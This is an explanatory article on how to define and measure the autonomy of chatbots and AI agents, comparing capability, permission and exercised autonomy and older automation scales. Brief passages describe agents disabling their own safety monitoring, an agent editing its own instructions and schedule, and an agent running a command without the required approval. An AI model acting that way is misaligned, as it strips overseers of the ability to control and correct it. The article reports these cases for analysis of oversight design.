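# Measuring the autonomy of chatbots and AI agents

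## What an autonomy level is supposed to tell us

An autonomy level is a category, usually numbered, on a scale of how far a system acts without human direction or involvement. Engineers drew up an early scale in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea machines, and the car industry has its own for driving automation. Researchers, companies and governments now want similar levels for chatbots, which hold conversations, and for AI agents, which also take actions such as editing files or sending email. They have not agreed on what autonomy means, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" either.

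### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A plain chatbot goes through the same steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user sends a message, the software around the model combines it with the developer's standing instructions and the earlier messages in the conversation to form the prompt. The software then converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens bit by bit, and the software turns them into words, which is why replies often appear a piece at a time.

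After the reply, the chatbot does nothing until the user writes again. The software then sends the conversation so far along with the new message, so the prompt grows with every exchange, up to a fixed maximum called the context window.

A chatbot of this kind can only produce words. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for example by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can cause the harm directly. This contrast fits code better than it fits a distressing conversation, where the words harm the person without any further step.

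### The agent cycle

An agent is a model with tools. A model can write an email, for example, but it needs a tool to send it. A tool call is the model's request to run something outside itself, such as a search, a command or a payment. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request with the tool's name and the details the tool needs, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

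The cycle runs as follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools.
2. The model returns a finished answer or one or more tool calls.
3. If there are tool calls, the application runs them and collects the results.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, now with the calls and results added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

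In Bolin's worked example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to the introductory file of a software project. The model first outputs a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. Eventually the model returns a message saying the diagram is in place, and control goes back to the user, who starts a new round by complaining that the diagram is missing something.

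Bolin calls everything between the user's input and that closing message one turn. In ordinary conversation a turn is one party's contribution, but an agent's turn includes all its work between two human inputs, which can involve hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

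For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the cycle on its own servers rather than on the developer's side. The model may search, read the results and search again several times before returning a response. The developer's application usually takes no part in these rounds, so it can't pause between them to consult anyone.

### Where a person can enter

The first point of entry is the instruction, which begins most turns. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out commercial agents, many participants considered the opening prompt high-stakes and essential to get right. But Staufer and colleagues found six business products whose agents can start work without a new instruction, when an email arrives or a database changes. A person instructed these agents earlier, while setting them up.

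With an approval prompt, an agent pauses to ask a person's permission before taking an action. Because the model can only request an action, the application can hold the request, show it to someone, and then run or refuse it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page for this feature of Claude Code, describes a Manual mode that stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network connections. A less strict mode allows edits within the working folder without approval. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In plan mode, the agent writes out what it intends to do and normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan.

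How much oversight an approval provides depends on what the person sees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company takes the first figure as a sign that people approve prompts out of habit, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". That reading is plausible, but Anthropic was defending a decision to drop the prompts. It also concedes that most of them probably concerned safe, routine commands, which careful reviewers would mostly approve too. The gap between the two figures is harder to dismiss, since users clearly do object when they can see a whole plan.

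Products also differ in when they ask the user for confirmation. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

A person can also interrupt an agent while it works, which requires a stop control and somebody watching. Of the 30 agents in the survey, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four run autonomously with no documented stop option. Interruption can partly replace approval. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Many of them seem to have moved from checking each step to monitoring the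 work as a whole. The figures come from a single coding product when manual approval was still its default, and experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks.

Sometimes the agent gives the person a chance to step in by stopping to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. The person has little control over whether this happens, because the agent asks only if the model detects that it needs help.

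The last opportunity is to review the work once it is done. A programmer can read through the changed files and undo the ones that are wrong, but a sent email usually can't be taken back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways people and agents fail each other, and one of them is returning control to the user only after consequential actions have begun or finished. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, so later review can repair most mistakes, at least in the work it sampled, nearly half of which was software engineering.

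### Who wants a level, and for what

A regulator wants to set a level above which certain duties apply, such as keeping records, obtaining approval or naming a responsible person. Singapore offers an early example of this thinking. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes guidance that tells organisations to limit their agents' autonomy and access to tools, and to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. Anyone who follows this guidance has to decide how much autonomy is too much and which checkpoints are significant. A good scale would help with the first decision and perhaps with the second.

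Evaluators want to compare systems, but researchers use the word "agent" for different things. Lassiter and Bent point out that it can mean a system that calls tools, one that pursues a goal over many steps or one that adapts over time, and that each needs different tests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports a pilot in which researchers rated applications by inspecting their code. A common scale would let evaluators compare such ratings. It could also capture risks that pass-or-fail tests miss. In an example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), one agent can earn money alone, while another fails alone but succeeds as soon as a user clicks "approve". A test of unaided success makes the second agent look much safer, although in practice the risks are similar.

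For developers, a level is a design choice. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can decide how often an agent must consult its user without changing the agent's model, tools or environment. They propose that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate" setting the maximum level at which the agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. Other developers could consult it before connecting their own agents to the certified one.

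Users have a more immediate need to know when they must pay attention. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* were often unsure what the agents could do and what they themselves should do while the agents worked. Some hesitated to send a prompt for fear that the agent would do far more than they wanted, which the study calls "prompt gambling". A label on the product would only partly solve this. Staufer and colleagues note that a single chat window can now lead to anything from a plain answer to autonomous action on the web, so users may not foresee which request will have real consequences.

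A regulator or certifier needs an upper limit on a system's autonomy that remains valid from month to month, while a user needs to know what the system is doing now. An evaluator wants to record what happened in a test, and a developer has to choose a level before the system has run. One number may be able to serve all of them, but it would have to be clear which of these things it describes.

### What the numbers mean

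Autonomy levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that the categories have an order but no defined distances between them. The term goes back to Stevens (1946). *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorted scales by the operations each one supports, and its classic example of an ordinal scale is mineral hardness, which ranks minerals without specifying how much harder one is than another. Similarly, a system at level 4 is more autonomous than one at level 2, but that does not make it twice as autonomous, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5.

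For this reason averages of levels mean little. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels 1 to 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, since the order stays the same. Suppose that two companies each run three agents, rated on a five-level scale:

| | Levels | Mean | Median | Same levels, relabelled | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
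| Company A | 1, 2, 5 | 2.7 | 2 | 1, 2, 41 | 14.7 | 2 |
| Company B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

With the usual labels, Company B's agents are more autonomous on average. With the new labels, Company A's average is about twice as high as Company B's, although the agents are the same. The median, or middle value, is higher for Company B with both sets of labels because it depends only on the order of the levels. Counting the agents at each level also avoids the problem, and it shows Company A's one highly autonomous agent, which neither average does.

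Stevens himself accepted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, but warned that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Syiem and Velloso describe a dispute over this practice that has lasted nearly a century. Some researchers defend averages when a score combines several questionnaire items, but there is wide agreement against averaging single ratings, and an autonomy level is normally a single rating.

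In Anthropic's study, for example, a Claude model scored the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, and watching an inbox for urgent business messages averaged 7.5. The model had no fixed criteria for each number, and Anthropic advises readers to use the scores only for comparison. They can help sort actions roughly into more and less autonomous, but nobody can say how much independence the half point between system checks and inbox monitoring represents.

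Unlike autonomy levels, durations can be compared as ratios. Fifty minutes is twice twenty-five, so it makes sense to say that the longest turns nearly doubled when they went from under 25 minutes to over 45. But an agent that works twice as long isn't necessarily twice as autonomous. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

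### Four test systems

Applying the scales to the same cases is the easiest way to see how they differ. The four systems below are invented examples that resemble existing products, but none describes a particular one.

- The companion chatbot exchanges text messages with a user who wants company. It has no tools. It replies when the user writes, and nobody checks a reply before the user reads it.
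- The phone agent answers calls for a shop and speaks with customers aloud. It can look up orders and may refund up to $50 without asking anyone. It has to pass larger refunds to a member of staff.
- The coding agent works on a programmer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. It asks before each command unless the programmer has switched approvals off. With approvals off, it carries on until it finishes, stops with a question or the programmer interrupts it.
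- The mail agent wakes on a schedule, reads the new messages in its owner's inbox and sends replies. The owner wrote its instructions once and does not need to be present when it runs, but can read the sent messages afterwards.

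## Autonomy compared with capability, agency and permission

Most people would call the mail agent autonomous, but they could mean that it can answer email alone, that its owner allows it to, or that it does so while the owner is asleep. Researchers have based definitions of autonomy on each of these meanings.

### Three definitions

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They started from robotics, where the word usually means the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. They wrote "designed" because they think developers choose how autonomous an agent will be. By "user" they mean whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system.

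Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe autonomy as a capacity to perform actions without external direction or control. (Their sentence uses the word "agency", but it is part of their discussion of autonomy and they use it to mean autonomy.) The control they mean usually comes from people, though it can also come from another AI system or some other mechanism. Lassiter and Bent take a similar definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which also treats autonomy as an ability.

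Anthropic studies autonomy in use and defines it as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. The company calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" because it depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises the agent. The same model can therefore be much more autonomous for one person than for another. Anthropic acknowledges that it uses the word somewhat informally.

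Suppose two programmers give the coding agent the same task. One approves every command, while the other turns approvals off and leaves the agent unattended. If autonomy is a capacity, the agent is equally autonomous in both cases, because supervision doesn't change what it can do. (The levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go on to propose also describe how closely a person supervises, so the two cases might fall at different levels.) By Anthropic's definition, the agent is far more autonomous in the second case. Feng and colleagues' definition can't be applied until someone decides which setting is "the design", because the developer built both. They probably intend each setting to be rated separately, since they place a single example agent at five different levels.

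The definitions also differ over whose involvement reduces an agent's autonomy. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition could treat that review as external control, which would make the agent less autonomous. Anthropic's definition mentions only humans, so the reviewing model makes no difference. The model also makes no difference under Feng and colleagues' definition, because it did not make the request and is not a user. A regulator who wants a responsible person in the process has good reason to count only humans.

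### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, though writers often use the words as synonyms. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" loosely includes whatever prompts a machine to act. The tools available to an agent limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web has little agency, yet it may be highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day and does many calculations that nobody checks. An agent that has many tools but constantly asks its user for feedback would have more agency and less autonomy.

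The example works, but it also shows that "autonomy" is ambiguous. Anthropic describes a highly autonomous agent as one that chooses its own actions and methods, with hardly any human involvement. The calculator agent meets only the second condition, since nobody watches it but it decides almost nothing. Discretion and lack of supervision often occur together in practice, but a single rating doesn't show which of them a system has.

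Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into a five-level scale of what a system can perceive and affect:

1. It works only with the text that people supply.
2. It can use safe local tools.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

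On this scale, how easily an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A payment, for example, is equally hard to recover whether or not a clerk signed for it. Safin and Balta give examples of both unequal combinations. One system updates official records, but only when a person triggers each step. Another continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page, but cannot change anything outside that page.

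The phone agent and the mail agent are at level 5, because refunds and sent emails are hard to undo. The coding agent is at level 4 while it edits files under version control, which keeps earlier copies, and at level 5 if one of its commands can publish the program. The companion chatbot is at level 1. The scale measures effects on records and outside systems, so harm to a user from a conversation does not raise the chatbot's level.

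Definitions differ on how autonomy relates to agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats independent operation as one of three parts of agency, along with how rigidly a system holds to its preferences and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. Under this definition, a calculator agent that runs unwatched has at least one component of agency to a high degree. Boddy and Joseph mainly want to separate agency from intelligence, which they think common agent tests mix together. A law that limited "agency" would restrict different systems depending on which definition it used.

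### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates AI systems on two scales. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) describes what a system can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) describes what the organisation authorises it to do. The paper draws this distinction from workplaces, where an employee may be able to do something and still need a manager's approval. The researchers work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the framework for its internal reviews of AI systems.

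| | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Performs one bounded task when a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people carry out every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plans, calls tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out multi-step work under supervision, where each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or another safeguard ("eyes on") |
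| 4 | Works out the steps from a goal and completes open-ended work | Pursues goals within limits set beforehand, without approval of single actions, even irreversible ones ("mind on") |
| 5 | Monitors itself, adapts and runs a whole operation | Makes and carries out decisions under policies set beforehand ("mind off") |

The phrases in quotation marks describe the human's role. Reviewers assign the levels as follows:

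1. They rate the capability of the whole system.
2. That rating sets the highest permission level they may consider. A C3 system can have A3 at most, a C4 system A4, and so on.
3. They ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, how far actions can be reversed, who is accountable and what safeguards exist.
4. If it is not, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system should not go into use without a redesign.

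Zheng and colleagues applied this to an agent that finds and repairs gaps in a large data platform, which includes live sensor readings from drilling. A supervising agent directs four specialised agents and can use several of them in turn for a single request. Each specialised agent rates only C3 and works in short chains of three or four steps. Together they rate C4 because, when asked to "find and fix data gaps", the system locates the gap, searches the logs for the cause and starts a repair job. The system does not reach C5 because it does not continuously monitor and adapt itself.

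The company nevertheless runs the system at A3. A person monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the platform. The company could also have chosen A2, where the system only recommends repairs, without rating its capability again. A second system, which helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil field reports a year, rates C3 but may only give advice. Its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record, and a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well.

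These cases show that an organisation can permit a system to do less than it appears able to do, and can change that permission without changing the system's rating. They are weaker evidence for the ratings themselves, because both systems belong to the company whose staff wrote the framework, and the researchers leave to future work the question of how much reviewers' judgements vary.

The four test systems would probably come out like this:

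| | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | C2 | A2 |
| Phone agent | C3 | A3 for refunds up to $50, A2 above that |
| Coding agent | C4 | A3 with approvals on, A4 with approvals off and nobody watching |
| Mail agent | C3 | A4 |

The mail agent breaks the rule in step 2. It completes a task its owner defined, which suggests C3, but it sends messages without approval and can't take them back, which is A4. A reviewer could avoid the conflict by calling its work open-ended and rating it C4. The ceiling is advice about what to permit, and people can ignore it. An owner at home, for example, can switch the agent on without any review.

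The calculator agent raises the opposite problem. It ranks near the bottom of the capability scale, so the ceiling would limit it to single tasks on request, yet letting it run unwatched seems harmless. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with their ceiling. The companion chatbot fits A2 only loosely, because at that level a person is supposed to stand between the advice and any harm, and a companion's words can hurt the person who reads them.

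### Autonomy as a design choice

Zheng and colleagues treat permission as something an organisation decides. Feng and colleagues make a broader claim about autonomy itself, which is that developers can choose it independently of capability. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement.
2. Developers can change how much involvement an agent requires while its model, tools and environment stay the same.
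3. This change leaves the agent's capability as it was.

It follows that two equally capable agents can differ in autonomy, and that a capability test alone cannot reveal how autonomous an agent is.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which is a definition. Someone who thinks of autonomy as a capacity will reply that an agent that asks permission still has its autonomy and merely isn't using it. This dispute is partly about the meaning of the word, since both sides can accept that the required involvement varies and that it affects what happens to the user.

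For the second premise, Feng and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. In the most autonomous version, the agent searches, analyses data and writes the report by itself. Every version uses the same model, tools and computer. This is a thought experiment, but products with adjustable approval settings already work similarly.

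The premise is sounder for some kinds of human involvement than for others. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the workflow always pauses at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. A developer can add a checkpoint to almost any agent, but escalation only works if the model has the skill to recognise when it needs help. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they ask how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Some less autonomous designs therefore require a more capable model than a design in which the agent never pauses for a human.

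The third premise holds if capability means what the agent can do alone. A pause for approval doesn't make the model worse at programming. But a person's involvement may make the work better or worse, so testing the agent and its user together could give a different result from testing the agent alone.

Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that does not fit well with their own argument. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a required success rate. The least help that suffices determines its autonomy level. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on skill, while their definition concerns how much user involvement its developers built in. If the developer installs a better model and changes nothing else, the agent may pass with less help and receive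 a higher level.

### Four objections

Capability limits how long an agent can usefully run alone. Suppose each step of a job succeeds 95% of the time and one uncorrected error spoils the result. A 20-step job then succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a person corrects four out of five errors, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the job succeeds about 82% of the time. Safin and Balta argue more generally that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so a reliable system's agency must be limited to what the model can handle by itself.

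Feng and colleagues can accept this objection. They claim only that autonomy can be designed independently, and they note that a weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that a developer could choose any level of autonomy for any task and still expect good work. Developers can always lower autonomy by adding checkpoints, but they can raise it only as far as the model is reliable on the task, unless they accept failures.

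The choice may also matter less for safety than it appears to. Feng and colleagues describe two money-earning agents that differ only in whether the user must click "approve". The two pose similar risks if the user intends harm, because a fraudster will approve the request. The approval step matters much more for accidents, because an honest user has good reason to refuse. It can stop a coding agent from deleting the wrong folder, provided the user reads the request. A regulator worried about deliberate misuse should look mainly at capability and tools, and treat the two agents alike.

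Users can also change an agent's autonomy through its settings. The developer of the coding agent may ship it with approvals on, but the programmer can easily switch them off. Anthropic concludes that autonomy results from the model, the user and the product together, and notes that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. That supports the claim that capability alone does not determine autonomy. Users' control over the settings also makes the word "designed" less accurate, since the developer designs a range of settings. An autonomy certificate would have to cover the most permissive setting a user can reach, or it would describe a product that many people aren't using.

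Finally, an agent may do more than anyone permitted. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Permissions that exist only in words depend on how the model interprets them. They are harder to get around when separate software enforces them, for example by holding a tool call until somebody approves it.

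Some products let the agent change even its own rules. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (Lahiri, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that wakes at set intervals, much as the mail agent does, and can edit the ordinary text files that hold its standing instructions and tool descriptions. Lahiri distinguishes between agents that keep to fixed settings, agents that change when and how often they act, and agents that create new tools or channels of communication. Lahiri's cases are illustrations and do not show how common such behaviour is. Still, an owner who set the mail agent to run once a day would want to know whether it could change that to once a minute.

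### Capability, permitted autonomy and exercised autonomy

The objections are easier to handle with three terms instead of one. Capability is what a system can do when nothing but its own skill limits it. Permitted autonomy is how far it may act without a person's involvement, and exercised autonomy is how far it in fact does so. Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent to fix a fault that affects several files, and that the agent is able to do the whole job alone:

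| What happens | Permitted autonomy | Exercised autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals are on, and the programmer reads and approves every command | No command without approval | No command runs without the programmer |
| Approvals are off, and the agent finishes the job | Any command | The whole job |
| Approvals are off, and the agent stops after ten minutes to ask which of two repairs to make | Any command | Ten minutes of work, then a human decision |
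| Approvals are on, but the agent finds a way to run a command without asking | No command without approval | One command, which is more than it was allowed |

The agent's capability is the same in every row. When the programmer switches approvals off, permitted autonomy rises at once, but exercised autonomy rises only if the agent uses the added freedom. In the third row the agent exercises less autonomy than it is permitted, and in the last row it exercises more, so permission is not a guaranteed upper limit on behaviour.

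The first row holds only if the programmer reads the commands. A programmer who approves commands out of habit leaves the same log as one who reads them carefully, even though the agent is in effect working alone. Counting approvals would then understate exercised autonomy, and an evaluator would need other evidence, such as how long the programmer looked at each command or whether they ever refused one.

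## Scales from automation research: who decides and who acts

Many autonomy scales descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of a remote machine, especially its arms and sensors. Divers were nearing the depths they could safely reach, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do their work underwater alone, so engineers added computer assistance to machines that people steered from a distance. With one system being developed at MIT, an operator could record a series of arm movements and later press a single button to make the arm unscrew a nut and put it in a box. The operator took back control by pulling on the control stick.

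The report's list of ten ways to divide such work became famous. Most writers now use a slightly different version from 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
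| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The middle levels of the list matter most. Suppose the mail agent has drafted a reply to a complaint while its owner is asleep. At level 4 the owner has to send the reply, and at level 5 the owner only has to approve it with one click, so nothing goes out overnight at either level. At level 6, if the owner has an hour to veto the reply, it goes out when the hour ends. At level 7 it goes out immediately, and the owner finds a notice in the morning.

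If the owner doesn't respond to a draft, the agent holds it at level 5 but sends it at level 6. An owner who is awake and reads every draft would see the same emails go out at either level. At level 7 the owner can no longer prevent a bad reply and can only apologise afterwards. The last three steps mainly reduce what the owner finds out. That can also do harm, because an owner who never hears about a bad reply won't correct the agent's instructions.

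Each level still covers very different arrangements. A system that gives people ten seconds to veto an action and one that gives them a whole day are both at level 6. Claude Code is at level 5 both when users click through routine permission prompts and when they review a whole plan.

The list also combines several questions. Levels 2 to 4 are about how many options the computer presents, levels 5 to 7 about who makes the final decision, and levels 7 to 10 about whether the computer tells the person what it did. Some sensible designs don't match any level, such as a computer that offers three options and then carries out the one the person picks. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

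### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the approach in 2000. They based their version on the stages by which people take in information and act on it, and rated a system separately on four functions:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying the action out

In a hospital, for example, a machine might alert staff to an abnormal symptom, combine several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver a drug through a pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a physician. Each of these four functions can be automated to a low or high degree, or anywhere in between. The ten levels of 1978 mostly describe the third function, which in this example is recommending a treatment.

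Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each task to the person, the computer or both, and named ten of the combinations, from "manual control" to "full automation". In "decision support", the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer carries it out. A coding agent that asks which of two repairs to make and then makes it is close to this level. The names are still in use. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) lists all ten while proposing levels for AI agents, but credits them to a later paper on robots.

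### Rating the four test systems

Each test system below has a rating of low, medium or high for each of the functions from 2000. "Low" means that a person does most of the work, "medium" means that the system needs a person for part of the work or for approval, and "high" means that the system does the work alone.

| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
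|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Low: it has only what the user types | High: it interprets the message alone | High: it settles on one reply, which nobody checks | High: the reply appears at once |
| Phone agent, refund up to $50 | Medium: the customer explains and the agent looks up the order | High: it works out whether a refund is due | High: it decides without staff | High: it makes the refund |
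| Phone agent, larger refund | Medium: as above | Medium: it sees that the sum exceeds its limit, and staff judge the rest | Low: staff decide | Low: staff make the refund |
| Coding agent, approvals on | High: it opens the files it needs | High: it looks for the cause of a fault alone | Medium: it proposes a command, which the programmer can refuse | High: it runs the approved command |
| Coding agent, approvals off | High: as above | High: as above | High: it picks its own commands | High: it runs them |
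| Mail agent | High: it fetches new messages on a schedule | High: it works out what each sender wants | High: it decides what to answer | High: it sends the reply |

Switching off approvals changes the coding agent's rating for deciding but not its rating for acting, because the agent runs the commands itself in both modes. The phone agent's $50 limit affects both ratings, because a member of staff takes over the decision and the payment above that amount.

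Some of these systems can't be ranked by overall automation. The coding agent with approvals on is rated higher than the chatbot on acquiring information but lower on choosing an action. Ranking the two would require deciding how much each function counts, and ordinal ratings give no basis for that.

The mail agent and the coding agent without approvals have identical ratings, but the original ten levels can distinguish them. The coding agent ends its work with a message about what it did, which puts it at level 7. The mail agent's owner learns what it sent only by looking, which puts it closer to level 8.

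The phone agent's level depends on who counts as "the person". A customer hears about a small refund immediately, as at level 7, while the shop's manager may find out only by checking the records, as at level 8. This problem did not arise in the undersea scale, which was based on a single operator who gave the orders and watched the results.

### Replies that advise and act at once

A chatbot's ratings depend on what counts as its action. Suppose a user writes that her brother hasn't called for a month, and the chatbot replies that he is probably busy and that she should phone him. The reply analyses the situation and recommends an action, but it may also comfort or upset her as she reads it.

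The chatbot's level depends on what counts as the action. If it is the phone call, the chatbot is at level 4, because it suggests the call and she decides whether to make it. Counting the reply itself as the action puts the chatbot nearer level 7, because the reply reaches her before anyone can stop it. The table uses the second reading. In undersea work, engineers could treat advice and action as separate stages because nothing would move if the operator ignored the computer's suggestion.

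Advice can also gain influence without any change to the software. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that only makes recommendations, but that clinicians come to trust so much that they rarely override it. The system is still classified as level 4 even though it makes most of the decisions in practice. The hospital's accountability rules may still be written as if the doctors were deciding.

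### Agents that change level during a task

An agent can move up and down the scale within minutes. Suppose the coding agent has to repair a fault and begins with approvals on:

| What happens | Approximate level |
|---|---|
| The agent opens files and lists the ones it has read | 7 |
| It describes two possible repairs and asks which to make | 3 |
| It proposes a command to test the chosen repair and waits for approval | 5 |
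| The programmer switches approvals off, and the agent runs the remaining commands and reports the result | 7 |

A single rating for the whole task would hide either the programmer's choice of repair (at level 7) or the commands that ran without approval (at level 3). An evaluator could use the level of the most consequential step, but would first have to judge whether that was the choice of repair or one of the later commands.

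Engin and Hand argue more generally that fixed categories suit AI agents badly, because authority moves between people and systems during use. They support this with examples and reasoning, not an experiment, and they would still keep categories but let authorities adjust the boundaries. Products also move between levels over longer periods. Mirsky places grammar checkers at "support", the lowest level above no autonomy, because the user decides whether to accept a correction, but notes that these tools now often correct text without the user's approval. On the 1978 scale, this is a move from level 5 to level 7 or higher.

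Changing levels can be a deliberate part of a design. Engineers have long studied "adaptive automation", in which the division of work changes with the situation or the operator's condition. A review by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The review also found, from limited research, that it helped operators notice failures and recover from them. These results support changing levels in a system built to do so, but they are weaker evidence about an agent whose model decides case by case whether to ask a question.

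### Whether the level affects human performance

The levels would be more useful to designers if they predicted how well people work with a system. An early experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995; results reprinted by MITRE, an American research organisation) compared manual work with four degrees of automation. Two of the four correspond to the middle steps of the 1978 scale. In one, the computer acted with the person's consent, and in the other, it acted unless the person intervened. Full automation gave the worst results.

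Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means a higher level within a function, automation of later functions, or both. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. They measured this with a correlation that is +1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relation.

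| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Eight experiments also reported how well participants did a second task alongside the main one, and they tended to do better with more automation (+0.29). Three experiments tested the second task after a breakdown and found no relation between performance and the amount of automation.

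More automation therefore helped people while it worked and left them worse off when it stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Bainbridge described a related irony of automation in 1983. The correlations do not measure how much worse people performed, because the meta-analysis used only the order of the results and counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

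The effect looked strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The second figure is much less reliable, since the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured work after a breakdown. The proposed explanation, that people who choose the actions themselves keep better track of the situation, is still plausible.

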